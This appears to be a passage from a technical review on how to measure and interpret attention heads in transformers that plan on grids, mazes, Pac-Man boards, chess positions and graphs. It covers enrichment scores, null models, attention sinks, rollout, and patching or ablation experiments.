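The AUC, a rank-based score, has a maximum of 1 for every kind of cell. For obstacles, it is the probability that a randomly chosen obstacle receives more attention than a randomly chosen cell of another kind, with ties counting as half. A head with no preference scores 0.5. The head in the 5 by 5 example scores 1, but so would a head that gave each obstacle 4.08% of its attention and every other cell 3.98%, because the AUC ignores the size of the difference. For the goal, the AUC on one map is the fraction of other cells that the goal outranks, so it needs to be averaged over many maps.

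The mean attended distance measures whether a head gives more weight to nearby cells. It is the sum of each cell's attention weight times its distance from the query cell, counted in moves and ignoring walls. In the 5 by 5 example it is 3.1 moves, compared with 3.4 for even attention. That head doesn't give cells more weight for being nearby. Its mean is slightly lower only because the wall is close to the query cell.

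### A precedent from protein models

Researchers have scored attention heads against spatial properties in models of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, so two amino acids far apart in the chain can end up close in space. The models receive only the chain, much as the Spatial Planning Transformer receives only a flattened list.

Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, counted two amino acids as in contact if they were within 8 angstroms of each other in the folded protein but at least six places apart in the chain. The minimum separation stops a head that only attends to the next few tokens from scoring well. For each head, they computed the share of attention weights above 0.3 that linked amino acids in contact. In the best head of each of five models, this share was between 44.5% and 63.2%, while only 1.3% of all amino acid pairs were in contact.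 Dividing the highest share by 1.3% gives an enrichment ratio of about 49, out of a possible 77.

A planner might need a different threshold. In the 5 by 5 example, no weight exceeds 0.13, so a cutoff of 0.3 would discard the head. Vig and colleagues also give a version of the score that adds up all the weights.

They tested whether each percentage exceeded the property's background frequency, correcting for the number of heads. They also compared the models with null models, in which any apparent preference is due to chance. The first two null models, one with random weights and one trained on shuffled sequences, produced no attention weights above 0.3, so there was nothing to score. They settled on a null model that shuffled each token's attention weights among the positions in the chain.

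A head could pass the significance test and still focus less on an amino acid than a head in the shuffled model did. Glutamine makes up 3.8% of the data, and the head that focused on it most gave it 7.1% of its attention, which easily passed the test. But the top head in the shuffled model gave it 9.2%. The result for proline was clear. It makes up 4.6% of the data, and the top head gave it 98.3% of its attention in the real model, compared with 7.6% in the shuffled one.

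A high score doesn't always show which property a head responds to. One head directed 64% of its strong weights at sites where cells chemically modify the protein, and 49% at sites where the protein binds other molecules. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so some sites must be of both kinds, and the head could be responding to either property. Vig and colleagues describe all of these analyses as "purely associative".

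### Searching through 40 heads

The Spatial Planning Transformer has 40 heads. If none of them had a preference for obstacles and a researcher tested each at a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false hit would be 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), assuming the tests are independent. Heads in one network probably aren't independent, but the expected number of false hits is two either way. Testing every head for three preferences (obstacles, the goal and nearby obstacles) raises that number to six.

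The Bonferroni correction, which Vig and colleagues used, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. At a 5% error rate, testing 40 heads requires a p-value of 0.00125 or less for each head. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the smallest possible p-value from B random draws is 1/(B + 1). Nineteen shuffled maps are therefore enough to test one head at the 5% level, but testing 40 heads takes at least 799.

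Another safeguard is to choose the head on one set of maps and measure it on another. Part of the top score among 40 heads is luck, which doesn't carry over to new maps. Training several copies of the network then shows whether such a head usually appears. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so head 3 in one copy may do the job of head 6 in another. Researchers should therefore compare the best heads in each copy, again choosing and scoring them on separate maps.

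An untrained network is a useful control because an architecture can produce patterns without learning. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) took the criteria neuroscientists use to identify cells that respond to places, borders or head direction, and applied them to networks built to recognise objects in images. Many units met the criteria, even in networks with random weights.

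The same thing is likely in a planner. All obstacles enter the first layer with the same content vector, and random query and key weights will generally score it differently from the vector for free cells. Roughly half of the untrained first-layer heads should therefore attend slightly more to obstacles than to free cells, consistently across maps. With enough maps, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. The important test is whether the trained heads' ratios are clearly larger than those of untrained heads over several random initialisations.

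### Nearness, clumps and edges

A head that responds only to distance can still have a high enrichment ratio for obstacles, like the earlier head whose 5 by 5 window was 40% wall. A baseline that uses position alone corrects for this. It averages the head's attention weight for each pair of positions over many maps, then adds up these averages over the cells that are blocked on the map being tested. The window head gives each cell in its window 4% on every map, so the baseline predicts 40% on obstacles. Dividing the head's actual share, also 40%, by this prediction gives a corrected ratio of 1. The baseline works only if obstacles vary in location, because if a wall is in the same place on every map, attention to the wall can't be separated from attention to its position.

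Another measure is the ratio of the attention an obstacle receives to the attention a free cell receives at the same distance. For the head in the previous section that attends more to both obstacles and nearby cells, an obstacle in its window receives 5.5% of the attention and a free cell 0.75%, a ratio of about 7.4. Outside the window the weights are much smaller, but the ratio is the same. For the head that responds only to distance, the ratio is 1.

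Obstacle cells also come in clumps. The training maps of Chaplot and colleagues contained at most five rectangles, so 30 blocked cells might belong to only two or three of them. If a head attends mostly to one corner of the map and a rectangle is there, many obstacle cells score highly at once. Counting the 30 cells as separate observations would therefore exaggerate the evidence. A shuffled control should keep the rectangles whole, for example by scoring the attention from one map against the obstacles of another. Shuffling individual weights, as Vig and colleagues did, would break up the head's spatial pattern and make chance results look rarer than they are.

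Map edges also complicate measurement. On a 15 by 15 grid, the average distance to a cell is about 7.5 moves from the centre but 14 from a corner, so a mean attended distance of 8 could indicate a slight preference for far cells if the query is at the centre, or a strong preference for near cells if it is in a corner. A fair comparison uses even attention from the same query cell. If a map generator never placed obstacles along the border, a head that merely avoided the border would have a ratio of 1.33 for obstacles. The position baseline also corrects for this.

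### Cells that attract attention whatever they contain

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a great deal of attention although they contribute little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of them. A common explanation is that the softmax forces a head's weights to add up to one, so when no token is relevant, the head puts its weight on a token that has little effect on its output. The sink is often the first token in language models and a patch of plain background in image models.

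In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) found attention sinks while debugging a robot's attention maps. The same few cells received high attention in all three camera views, in every frame, and average maps from different episodes had a correlation of 0.97. Twelve cells received 31.9% of all the attention on the images. A few abnormally large position vectors caused the sinks, including one with a length of 313 when the mean was 22.

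Larchenko and colleagues added extra tokens to absorb the spare attention and replaced the outlying position vectors with averages of their neighbours. The attention maps then followed objects and the robot's grippers. The researchers have no evidence that the changes made the robot more successful, so the improvement in the maps may have had little to do with its behaviour.

A sink can distort an enrichment ratio in either direction. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in one translation model, the end-of-sentence token takes about 83% of the attention and the content words about 12%. Suppose one free cell in the 5 by 5 grid took 83% and the head divided the rest as before. Obstacles would receive about 11%, for a ratio of 0.56, and the head would seem to avoid them. If the sink were an obstacle instead, the ratio would be about 4.7.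 The AUC is less sensitive, and would fall only from 1 to 0.95 with the sink on a free cell.

One way to find sinks is to add up the attention each token receives from all queries and flag totals far above the average. Su and colleagues cite a study that set the threshold at 1,000 times the average. That threshold cannot flag any cell on a 225-cell map, because even a cell that received all the attention from every query would have only 225 times the average. A planner needs a lower threshold and a check on what the flagged cell contains, since a head that looks up the goal would give the goal cell a high total even if the goal were not a sink.

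After finding a sink, a researcher can either leave it out of the attention map and rescale the remaining weights, or remove it from the network and run the network again. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when a sink is removed from an image model, other tokens can take over its role. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that in models that combine images with text, removing an image sink sent its attention to a sink in the text, but the models' answers stayed nearly the same.

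It is unknown whether the Spatial Planning Transformer has attention sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) argues that different architectures must produce sinks by different mechanisms, so results from language models don't settle the question. The planner has no special tokens, so any sink would have to be a map cell. Obstacles are plausible candidates, because the network's output for them is always −1 and their tokens may contain little that other cells need. If obstacles do act as sinks, high attention to a wall could mean that the head is idle.

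### Paired maps

Two maps that differ in one respect can separate many of these explanations. The table lists what four simple first-layer heads would do.

| Head | Move only the goal | Move only a wall | Change only the query cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the goal | Attention follows the goal | No change | Attention stays on the goal |
| Looks up obstacles | No change | Attention follows the wall | Attention stays on obstacles |
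| Favours nearby cells | No change | No change | Attention follows the query cell |
| Has a sink at a fixed location | No change | No change | No change |

Moving a wall is better than deleting it because attention weights are shares of a fixed total. Deleting obstacles that received a lot of attention would increase the attention weight on every other cell, even if the head's scores for those cells stayed the same.

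*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) used paired inputs to show that the sink in language models depended on the kind of token, not its position. When the researchers moved the marker that opens a text from the start to position 8, the sink in two models moved with it. When they put an uncommon word at the start instead, no sink formed there.

This matters for the goal, which is also a distinctive token that appears once in every input. If attention follows the goal from map to map, the head isn't just favouring a location, but it could still be using the goal as a sink. Testing whether the plan depends on that attention requires intervening on the network. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) make the same argument about attention patterns in general.

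### Weighting attention by what the head copies

A partial check on sinks is to measure how large a vector the head copies from each token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replace the attention weight αᵢⱼ with the length of the vector that cell j contributes to cell i:

```
‖ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) ‖,   where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O
```

Here W_V and W_O are the value and output weights, and b_V is a constant that some networks add. A cell with a large attention weight contributes almost nothing if its vector f(x) is tiny.

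Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to the language model BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The marker that separates two passages received large attention weights, but its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. In a translation model, the new measure also reduced the error rate for matching words with their translations, from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best layer.

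If a planner's bright obstacles stayed bright after this weighting, the head would at least be copying something from them. But a long vector may still be useless, so the measure can rate a useless head as more focused on the goal than a head that could help the plan. This happens with the previous section's two heads, which each put 60% of their attention on the goal. One copied the goal marker, and its output never changed. Under the new measure, the goal accounts for 100% of what that head gathers. The other copied column numbers, which could help the plan, but the goal accounts for only 27% of what it gathers when the goal is in column 2 and 69% when it is in column 12.

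Vectors from different cells can also cancel when the head adds them up, and the measure doesn't cover what the feed-forward layers or later heads do with the result.

### Combining layers with attention rollout

After the first layer, a bright cell may be passing on information from somewhere else. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, tries to trace attention back to the original input. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix W and mixes that with the identity matrix I, which stands for the information each token keeps:

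```
A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I
```

The rollout is the product of the matrices of successive layers. Suppose that in the first layer a free cell attends entirely to the goal, and in the second layer the query cell attends entirely to that free cell. The second layer's attention map shows only the free cell, but rollout gives the free cell 25% and the goal at least another 25%, which shows the indirect route from the goal to the query cell.

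Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn to see how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, rollout had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. In the first layer, raw attention had the higher correlation, 0.69 compared with 0.32 for rollout. On a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences, they compared both methods with a gradient-based measure of importance and found very low correlations, 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

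Rollout also obscures differences between query cells. If all five layers of a 15 by 15 planner attended evenly, each query cell's map would put 3.6% of the weight on that cell and 0.43% on every other cell, so the maps for any two query cells would be almost the same. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this tendency toward similar maps in transformers that predict people's age from metabolic data, and found that it strengthened with depth. They caution that a shared attention profile is not in itself evidence that the network has learned anything.

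Rollout averages the heads, so it can't single out one that attends to obstacles. It also leaves out the value and output weights and the feed-forward layers, so in the two-layer example it would give the goal the same score even if the free cell had copied nothing from it.

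## What do heads specialise in when other grid and maze transformers are examined?

Researchers have found heads in several other transformers for grids, mazes or boards that do much the same job across inputs. These jobs are often not ones a person would think of. In a Pac-Man network, one head attends to rewards but hardly to the ghosts that can catch Pac-Man. In a maze solver, two heads divide the cells between them in a checkerboard pattern. Some maze solvers read the maze as a list of open passages, so walls have no tokens for a head to attend to.

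### A Pac-Man network that imitates monkeys

Lin and colleagues trained a transformer to predict which way a monkey would steer Pac-Man at the next junction. The games come from *Monkey plays Pac-Man with compositional strategies and hierarchical decision-making*, an earlier study in which two monkeys earned drops of juice when Pac-Man ate pellets, fruit and energizers. An energizer makes the two ghosts edible for a while. If a normal ghost catches Pac-Man, the monkey gets a time-out.

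The network receives two frames from just before the junction, cut into 224 patches of 2 by 2 tiles. An extra token gathers information from the patch tokens, and the network uses it to predict the monkey's choice. After comparing several sizes, Lin and colleagues chose a network with two layers of two heads each, which predicted 87.7% of the choices correctly.

This network is much easier to inspect than the Spatial Planning Transformer. Four attention maps (two heads in each of two layers) show everything the extra token attends to in one prediction. In the first layer, that token's vector is the same in every game, so the score it gives a patch depends only on the patch's objects and its place in the maze. Lin and colleagues calculated the contributions of both from the trained weights. The result is a lookup of object types, much like the lookup of cell types that could produce an obstacle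 pattern in the Spatial Planning Transformer, but here the weights show that training produced the lookup.

One first-layer head scores Pac-Man far higher than anything else. Its scores for places pick out the maze's junctions and passages, so Lin and colleagues suggest that it helps work out where Pac-Man can go. The other head gives high scores to things that earn juice, and its average attention to them rises with the reward, which for fruit ranges from 3 drops for a cherry to 17 for a melon. Edible ghosts, worth 8 drops, also score highly. Normal ghosts score low, as do beaten ghosts, which can neither harm Pac-Man nor earn juice.

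Neither first-layer head clearly separates dangerous ghosts from harmless ones, although a person listing the important things in Pac-Man surely would. This may be because the network imitates monkeys, whose choices may have depended less on danger than on juice. Lin and colleagues show two scenes in which the monkey went for a nearby reward and ignored the ghosts, and in one of them a ghost caught Pac-Man.

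The network can still take normal ghosts into account. In the second layer, after the patches have exchanged information, the extra token's score for a ghost can also depend on how close the ghost is to Pac-Man. To find out which exchanges matter, Lin and colleagues used a procedure they call targeted attention removal. They kept each patch's own content but replaced what it gathered from other patches in the first layer with information from an altered scene. They then compared the second layer's attention with its attention in the normal run.

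| Objects in the altered scene | Second-layer attention |
|---|---|
| None | Changed greatly |
| Only Pac-Man | Changed little |
| Only Pac-Man, moved to a random junction | Changed greatly |
| Only Pac-Man, approaching the same junction from another side | Changed little |

The second layer's attention to an object therefore depends on Pac-Man's position, and hardly at all on the other objects. For example, the layer can attend to a normal ghost when Pac-Man is at one junction but not when Pac-Man is at another. But Lin and colleagues measured only the correlation between attention scores, and didn't check whether the network's output direction changed, so the test doesn't show that the decision depends on any of this attention.

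They also condensed the attention into a formula that adds a fixed value for each object on a tile to a value that depends on the object, the tile and Pac-Man's junction. The sum matched the network's overall attention almost perfectly. A newer version of the paper, retitled *From Transformer to Biology*, treats the reward-driven attention as a gain modulator, which scales another signal up or down instead of adding to it.

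### Does it matter that the monkeys looked at the same places?

Lin and colleagues had also recorded where the monkeys looked, so they could check the attention maps against gaze, which is possible for few planners. They used attention rollout to combine the layers' maps. In this network, the term that multiplies the two layers' attention is very small, so rollout is roughly the sum of the two maps.

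They ranked the patches by attention and averaged over many decisions. Patches with more attention were closer to the monkey's gaze, with a rank correlation of 0.9995. This is so high partly because averaging removes most of the noise. In single decisions the correlation varied, but it was positive more often than negative.

The real attention maps matched the monkeys' gaze better than two controls did, one that shuffled attention among all patches and one that shuffled it only among patches containing objects. The match therefore isn't just a shared preference for patches with something in them. It could still come largely from a shared preference for Pac-Man, which both the monkeys and the network attended to heavily. A control with attention fixed on Pac-Man and the tiles around it would have tested this.

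The network's attention also matched the monkey's gaze more closely than people's choices did. Ten volunteers looked at 100 scenes and marked the tiles they thought most relevant to the coming decision. Their tiles were farther from the monkey's gaze than an equal number of tiles with the highest attention. The instructions put the volunteers at a slight disadvantage by discouraging them from marking Pac-Man, so the researchers added Pac-Man's tile to their answers.

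Even a close match between attention and gaze is only indirect evidence of how the network decides. Eye movements depend on eyesight and eye control as well as thought, and *Through the Looking Glass*, a paper on eye tracking and language models, cautions that similar patterns of gaze and attention need not come from the same mechanism. Lin and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a network trained on the second monkey's games, which is more useful for judging specialisation. The heads in this network divided the work in a similar way, and its reward head followed the size of the rewards even more closely.

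### Mazes as lists of passages

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave transformers mazes written as text. The text lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, then the start and the target, and the transformer continues it with a path, one cell at a time. Each cell has its own token, but the tokens don't indicate which cells are next to each other.

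Ivanitskiy and colleagues identified what they called an adjacency head in the last layer of the smaller of their two networks. In 200 examples, it attended overwhelmingly to cells one step from the current position along open passages, so it seemed to distinguish connected cells from those that were merely next to each other in the grid. Some attention went to cells three, five or another odd number of steps away. Attention to grid neighbours on the far side of a wall would produce this pattern, because any path to a neighbouring cell takes an odd number of steps.

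The same network often made illegal moves. On mazes without forks, the kind it was trained on, only 54.3% of its paths stayed within the open passages. A head that partly attends through walls could contribute to such errors, but the researchers didn't test this.

Another head, in the second layer, attended to the marker that closes the description of the target. This marker is identical in every maze and is a separate token just after the target cell, so in a picture of its attention the head would seem to attend right beside the goal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues guessed that a later head uses the marker to find the target. The marker might also be an attention sink. They picked out heads by measuring how directly each one's output favoured the correct next token, which is only correlational evidence, and left experiments that remove heads for later work.

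### From an attention pattern to a changed route

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examines two more accurate networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, each with six layers. Stan has eight heads per layer, learned a vector for each position in the text, and solves 96.6% of mazes. Terry has four heads per layer, uses rotary embeddings, and solves 94.3%. The mazes contain no loops, so each has only one solution.

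Each connection in the list takes up four tokens: a cell, a connecting symbol, another cell and a semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's heads and all of Terry's attend from the semicolon to the tokens one or three places back, which are the two cells. The semicolon has no meaning in the maze, but the network gathers the two ends of a passage there.

Two of Stan's heads divide this work by cell parity. One attends more to even cells, whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and the other attends more to odd cells. Neighbouring cells always have opposite parity, so every connection joins an even cell to an odd one and each of these heads can collect one end. A third head often splits its attention between both ends and sometimes takes the place of the odd head.

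Mazes don't require this pattern, because a single head that split its attention equally between the two cells would deliver the sum of their vectors, which could identify the pair just as well. Terry's heads show the pattern only in particular regions of the maze, where they attend more to even or odd cells.

Stan's heads also change their behaviour partway through the list, so a description based only on the beginning would be wrong for the rest. After about position 100, or roughly the 25th connection, they attend five and seven tokens back, to the two cells of the previous connection.

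Spies and colleagues then examined what the heads copy by multiplying each cell's starting vector by the head's value and output weights and measuring the length of the result. In Stan, the head that attends to even cells produces longer vectors for even cells, and the other two mostly produce them for odd cells. The scoring part and the value part therefore favour the same cells. In Terry, the pattern is again much weaker.

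The researchers next tested whether the network stores the connections in a usable form. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the vectors that leave the first layer. This is a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few features, which may each have a recognisable meaning. To find the features for a particular connection, the researchers trained decision trees to predict, from the features at a semicolon, whether that connection had just appeared. Comparing mazes with and without the connection didn't isolate its features reliably, because adding a connection can also change the route and everything related to it.

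In Terry, one feature was enough to identify each connection. Stan used two, one specific to that connection and another that was active for all connections. Terry therefore has the simpler representation, even though its attention maps are harder to interpret.

To link the heads to the features, Spies and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one recorded on other inputs. At a connection's semicolon, they replaced a head's output with its average over 500 examples without that connection. The features for the connection changed in both models, following the same even and odd split in Stan but showing no clear pattern in Terry. The vectors that Stan's heads write also closely matched the features, but only after the researchers subtracted some of the general feature, choosing the amount that gave the best match.

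Finally, they altered the features and observed the route. To open a passage that the maze lacked, they set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen. To close a passage, they set its feature to zero. They ran 200 examples for each connection and counted a run as a success if the network's path fitted the altered maze. Opening passages worked better than closing them.

The evidence for this asymmetry comes from Terry alone. In Stan, opening a passage worked in 35% of cases and closing one never worked. But the closing tests start from a maze with an additional connection, and Stan can't handle lists longer than those in its training, which would explain why closing failed.

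Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Opening a passage is also a larger intervention than closing one. It writes a strong feature at every semicolon in the list, whereas closing a passage changes little except at a single semicolon, because the feature is almost always zero at the others. Even after the feature is removed, the tokens for the two cells remain in the list, so later layers might recover the connection from them.

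This bears on obstacles because a wall in these mazes is a missing connection. It was easier to make Terry plan through a wall than to make it treat an open passage as blocked. The experiments on features show that the route depends on stored information about passages, and the patching shows that first-layer heads help to store it. Spies and colleagues didn't remove those heads and measure the route, so they didn't directly test whether the heads affect it.

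### The same architecture with different training

A head's job also depends on what the network had to learn. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 4 by 4 grids. The cells in each grid had new random two-letter names, and the text described a walk by alternating between these names and compass directions. The networks had to infer the layout from the walk, without a map.

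| Training text | Task | Result on 5 by 5 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks of 120 steps | Predict the next direction and cell | 98.3% of next steps correct |
| Walks that visit all 16 cells once | Give a shortest path to a goal | 3.6% of straight paths from edge to edge correct |
| The same, then random walks of 10 to 50 steps | Give a shortest path to a goal | 78% of straight paths from edge to edge correct |

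The second network was perfect on its own kind of problem but failed completely when the walk had a different length. The first network, which was never given a goal, generalised best, although predicting one legal step is easier than finding a shortest path.

To compare how the networks worked, Baumgartner and colleagues set the vectors of all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer at a time. The first network, which had to complete loops of 4 to 12 moves, almost always failed when the directions were zeroed in the early layers and always succeeded when they were zeroed at layer 8 or later. By then it no longer needed the list of moves, presumably because it had worked out its position. The two goal-directed networks improved only gradually as the zeroing moved to later layers, and they still depended on the directions in the last layers. Their task was different, which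 could explain part of the contrast.

Only the first network's heads were examined closely. In layer 1, several of them attend from the latest direction to the cell before last. If a walk goes from cell aa north to bb and then south, the cell before last is aa, which is the right answer. A head that copies it can therefore solve a two-move loop without a map. This shortcut also suits short walks, because turning back is always legal and leads to a cell whose name has already appeared. The network's accuracy was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% at around 11 steps, and rose above 96% beyond 30, when its bias towards turning back had almost vanished.

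Patching indicates that layer 1's output at a direction token mainly specifies which way to move, although the attention pattern suggests that these heads copy a cell. Baumgartner and colleagues took this output from one walk and inserted it into another walk with a different direction. In 97.4% of trials, the network moved in the first walk's direction from its place in the second walk. It output the cell from the first walk in only 2.2%.

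It is unclear how much this reveals about attention, because the paper describes the inserted vector in one place as the output of attention and in another as the layer's whole hidden state. If it is the hidden state, it would include the direction token's own content, so we would expect it to carry the direction.

When the researchers kept one layer 1 head at a time and set the other eleven to zero, six of the twelve heads could each transfer the direction in at least 60% of trials. Removing any one of those six might have little effect, because the others could also transfer the direction. A search for a single direction head would miss this redundancy. The paper doesn't examine individual heads in the two networks that planned towards a goal, so it leaves open whether either had a head that attended to the goal.

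In a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, attention can be essential in one pass and almost unnecessary in another, as in Shen and colleagues' maze network. A label such as "obstacle head" would then need to specify the pass as well as the head.

### A chess head that attends to a future square

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program whose network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The network normally guides a search through possible moves, but it can also choose a move without searching. It has 15 layers with 24 heads each. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that some of these heads pass information between the squares of present and future moves.

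The chess network Leela has to choose only the next move. But when the best line was a move by White, a reply by Black and a second move by White, Jenner and colleagues found heads that attend from the square where the first move will end to the square where the third will end. Setting that one attention weight to zero, out of the 4,096 in the head, lowered the odds of the correct move by an unusually large amount. A simple linear-style classifier could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

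A label based on the contents of the board would miss what such a head does, because the square it attends to may be empty and matters for what will happen there. Leela is therefore a useful precedent for a grid planner, where a head in a later layer might attend to an obstacle because it blocks the intended route.

Jenner and colleagues tested positions chosen to make look-ahead likely. They used puzzles that Leela solved, that had one clearly best line, and that were hard to judge without considering future moves. Their experiments show that look-ahead exists in the network, but not how often it determines an ordinary move.

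Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted such puzzles by whether the moves end on the same square or different ones. The results depended heavily on this distinction. The table shows which heads strongly affected the correct move when Cruz patched them with activations from an altered board.

| Where the three moves end | Heads with a strong effect |
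|---|---|
| The reply captures the piece that just moved, and the third move goes elsewhere | Head 12 in layer 12 |
| All three on the same square | Heads 10 and 13 in layer 11 |
| The third move captures the piece that just replied | None |
| Three different squares | None |

The largest effect came from head 12 in layer 12, in puzzles of the first type. The log odds of the correct move fell by 0.73, which roughly halves the odds. That head also mattered for the fifth and seventh moves in longer puzzles, so its role is not limited to the third move. For some other heads, the effect depended on whether checkmate was near.

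Cruz's results suggest that a head can matter in one kind of position but look unimportant when its effect is averaged over test positions that are mostly of another kind. The same could happen in a planner if a head affects the route only when a wall forces a detour and most test maps have a clear way to the goal.

Leela can play the wrong move even when its look-ahead heads work. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have chosen at each one. They found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the full network got wrong. In 45.6% of them, the winning line ended in checkmate.

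Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles. The squares of future moves still had an unusually large influence, and setting the same kind of attention weight to zero still lowered the odds of the correct move. The effects were somewhat smaller, as one would expect, since the network already gave the correct move a lower probability. Most of the correct moves were forcing, often sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. When the researchers steered its internal activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

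In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move was still Leela's first choice after the last attention step but lost its lead in the feed-forward layer that follows, so a picture of the attention heads would not show the change.

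## What happens to the plan when attention to the goal is removed?

No published experiment appears to have removed only the attention to the goal in a grid planner and measured the resulting route. The closest experiments use small transformers that find paths through graphs. Some heads in these transformers put nearly all their attention on the goal. In one of these transformers, removing that attention barely changes one output, although it must disrupt another.

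### Three ways to intervene

The interventions described here change one part of the network's computation and leave the input alone, whereas moving or deleting an object in the input changes everything the network computes from it. The head in the earlier example puts 60% of its attention on the goal of a 15 by 15 map, spreads the rest evenly and copies column numbers. With the goal in column 12, it delivers 10.4 to the query cell. The table shows what it would deliver after each intervention, and which goal column would normally produce that number.

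| Intervention | Head delivers | Normal for a goal in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | Column 12 |
| Set the head's output to zero | 0 | No column |
| Remove attention to the goal, don't rescale | 3.2 | No column |
| Remove attention to the goal and rescale | 8.0 | Column 8 |
| Patch in the output from another map | 4.4 | Column 2 |

Ablating a head means overwriting its whole output, most simply with zeros. Later layers never normally receive a zero from this head, so a bad plan might result from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information. This can make even a head that carries no information seem essential. For example, the companion head that copied the goal marker outputs 0.6 on every map, and later layers may depend on that constant. Replacing the output with its average over many maps avoids this problem. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead spreads the head's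 attention evenly, as Shen and colleagues did in their maze network. This removes the head's preferences but leaves its value part working.

Attention removal is narrower because it cuts only the link from a query cell to one other cell within the head. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) sets the chosen scores to the most negative number the computer can represent just before the softmax, which turns them into weights of zero. The remaining weights still add up to one, so in our example each grows by a factor of 2.5. The head then delivers the average column of the other cells, about 8, which later layers would treat as a goal in the middle of the map. The plan would probably fail because it had the wrong goal rather than no goal.

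Removing attention also cuts only the links the researcher chooses. If another cell has already copied the goal's position, the query cell can still get it from there. The same paper had to exclude the first word of each response from its measurements, because the model predicts that word from a token inside the block of text that later tokens could no longer attend to.

Activation patching, which Spies and colleagues used on their maze solvers, replaces activations from one input with activations from another. If patching in the head's output from a map with the goal in column 2 made the planner's route turn towards column 2, the head's output would carry the goal's column in a form that the network uses. Such a turn would be better evidence than a worse plan, since almost any damage can make a plan worse.

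Patching experiments also need controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with two others. One uses activations from an input that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, and the other is applied to the same number of randomly chosen heads. In a planner, the first control could use activations from a map with the same goal but different walls. If that patch changed the route as much as a patch from a map with a different goal, the effect wouldn't be specific to the goal.

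A patched value can be normal by itself but unusual in combination with the model's other activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, cites evidence that some large patching effects occur because the patch activates pathways the model never uses on normal inputs. The library therefore measures how far each patched activation lies from the usual range and flags the outliers.

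Patching can also identify the wrong head as responsible for a behavior. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this problem in a language model given contradictory examples. Patching a head that detects the contradiction makes the contradiction disappear, which leaves nothing for other heads to resolve. Similarly, if an early head in a planner detects a wall, patching in its output from a map without the wall could restore a straight route, but this wouldn't show that the head computes detours.

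### A head fixed on the target

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find paths through a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. Each network received only a source and a target, and had to write out a path between them one node at a time. The input never listed the edges, so the network had to learn a single graph of 100 to 500 nodes from example paths.

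The networks with one layer and one head put almost all their attention on the target when predicting the next node. This was clearest on graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, where the networks were also most accurate. The target is always the second token, so a head can find it by position alone. The head's attention map looks the same whatever the target is, and only the content it copies changes.

To work out what that content could be, Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose attention they fixed on the target by hand. If the current node is i and the target is t, the probability that the next node is k is

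```
exp(M[i,k] + V[t,k])  /  Σⱼ exp(M[i,j] + V[t,j])
```

The feed-forward layer supplies row i of the table M, which holds a weight for every possible next node given the current node i. The attention head supplies row t of the table V, which holds a weight for every possible next node given the target t. Training tends to raise M for edges that appear in the example paths, and V[t,k] if node k appeared after the start of some path that ended at t.

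Consider a graph with four nodes and three edges:

```
A → B → D
A → C
```

Suppose the example paths include the full path from A through B to D, and training has set each table entry to 4 where those paths gave evidence for it and to 0 elsewhere. The network is at A and the target is D.

| Next node | From the row for A | From the row for D | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% |
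| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 96.4% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.8% |
| D | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.8% |

Only B has both an edge from A and a record of leading to D. If the row for D were all zeros, B and C would each have a probability of 49.1%, so the network would move to C, a dead end, about half the time.

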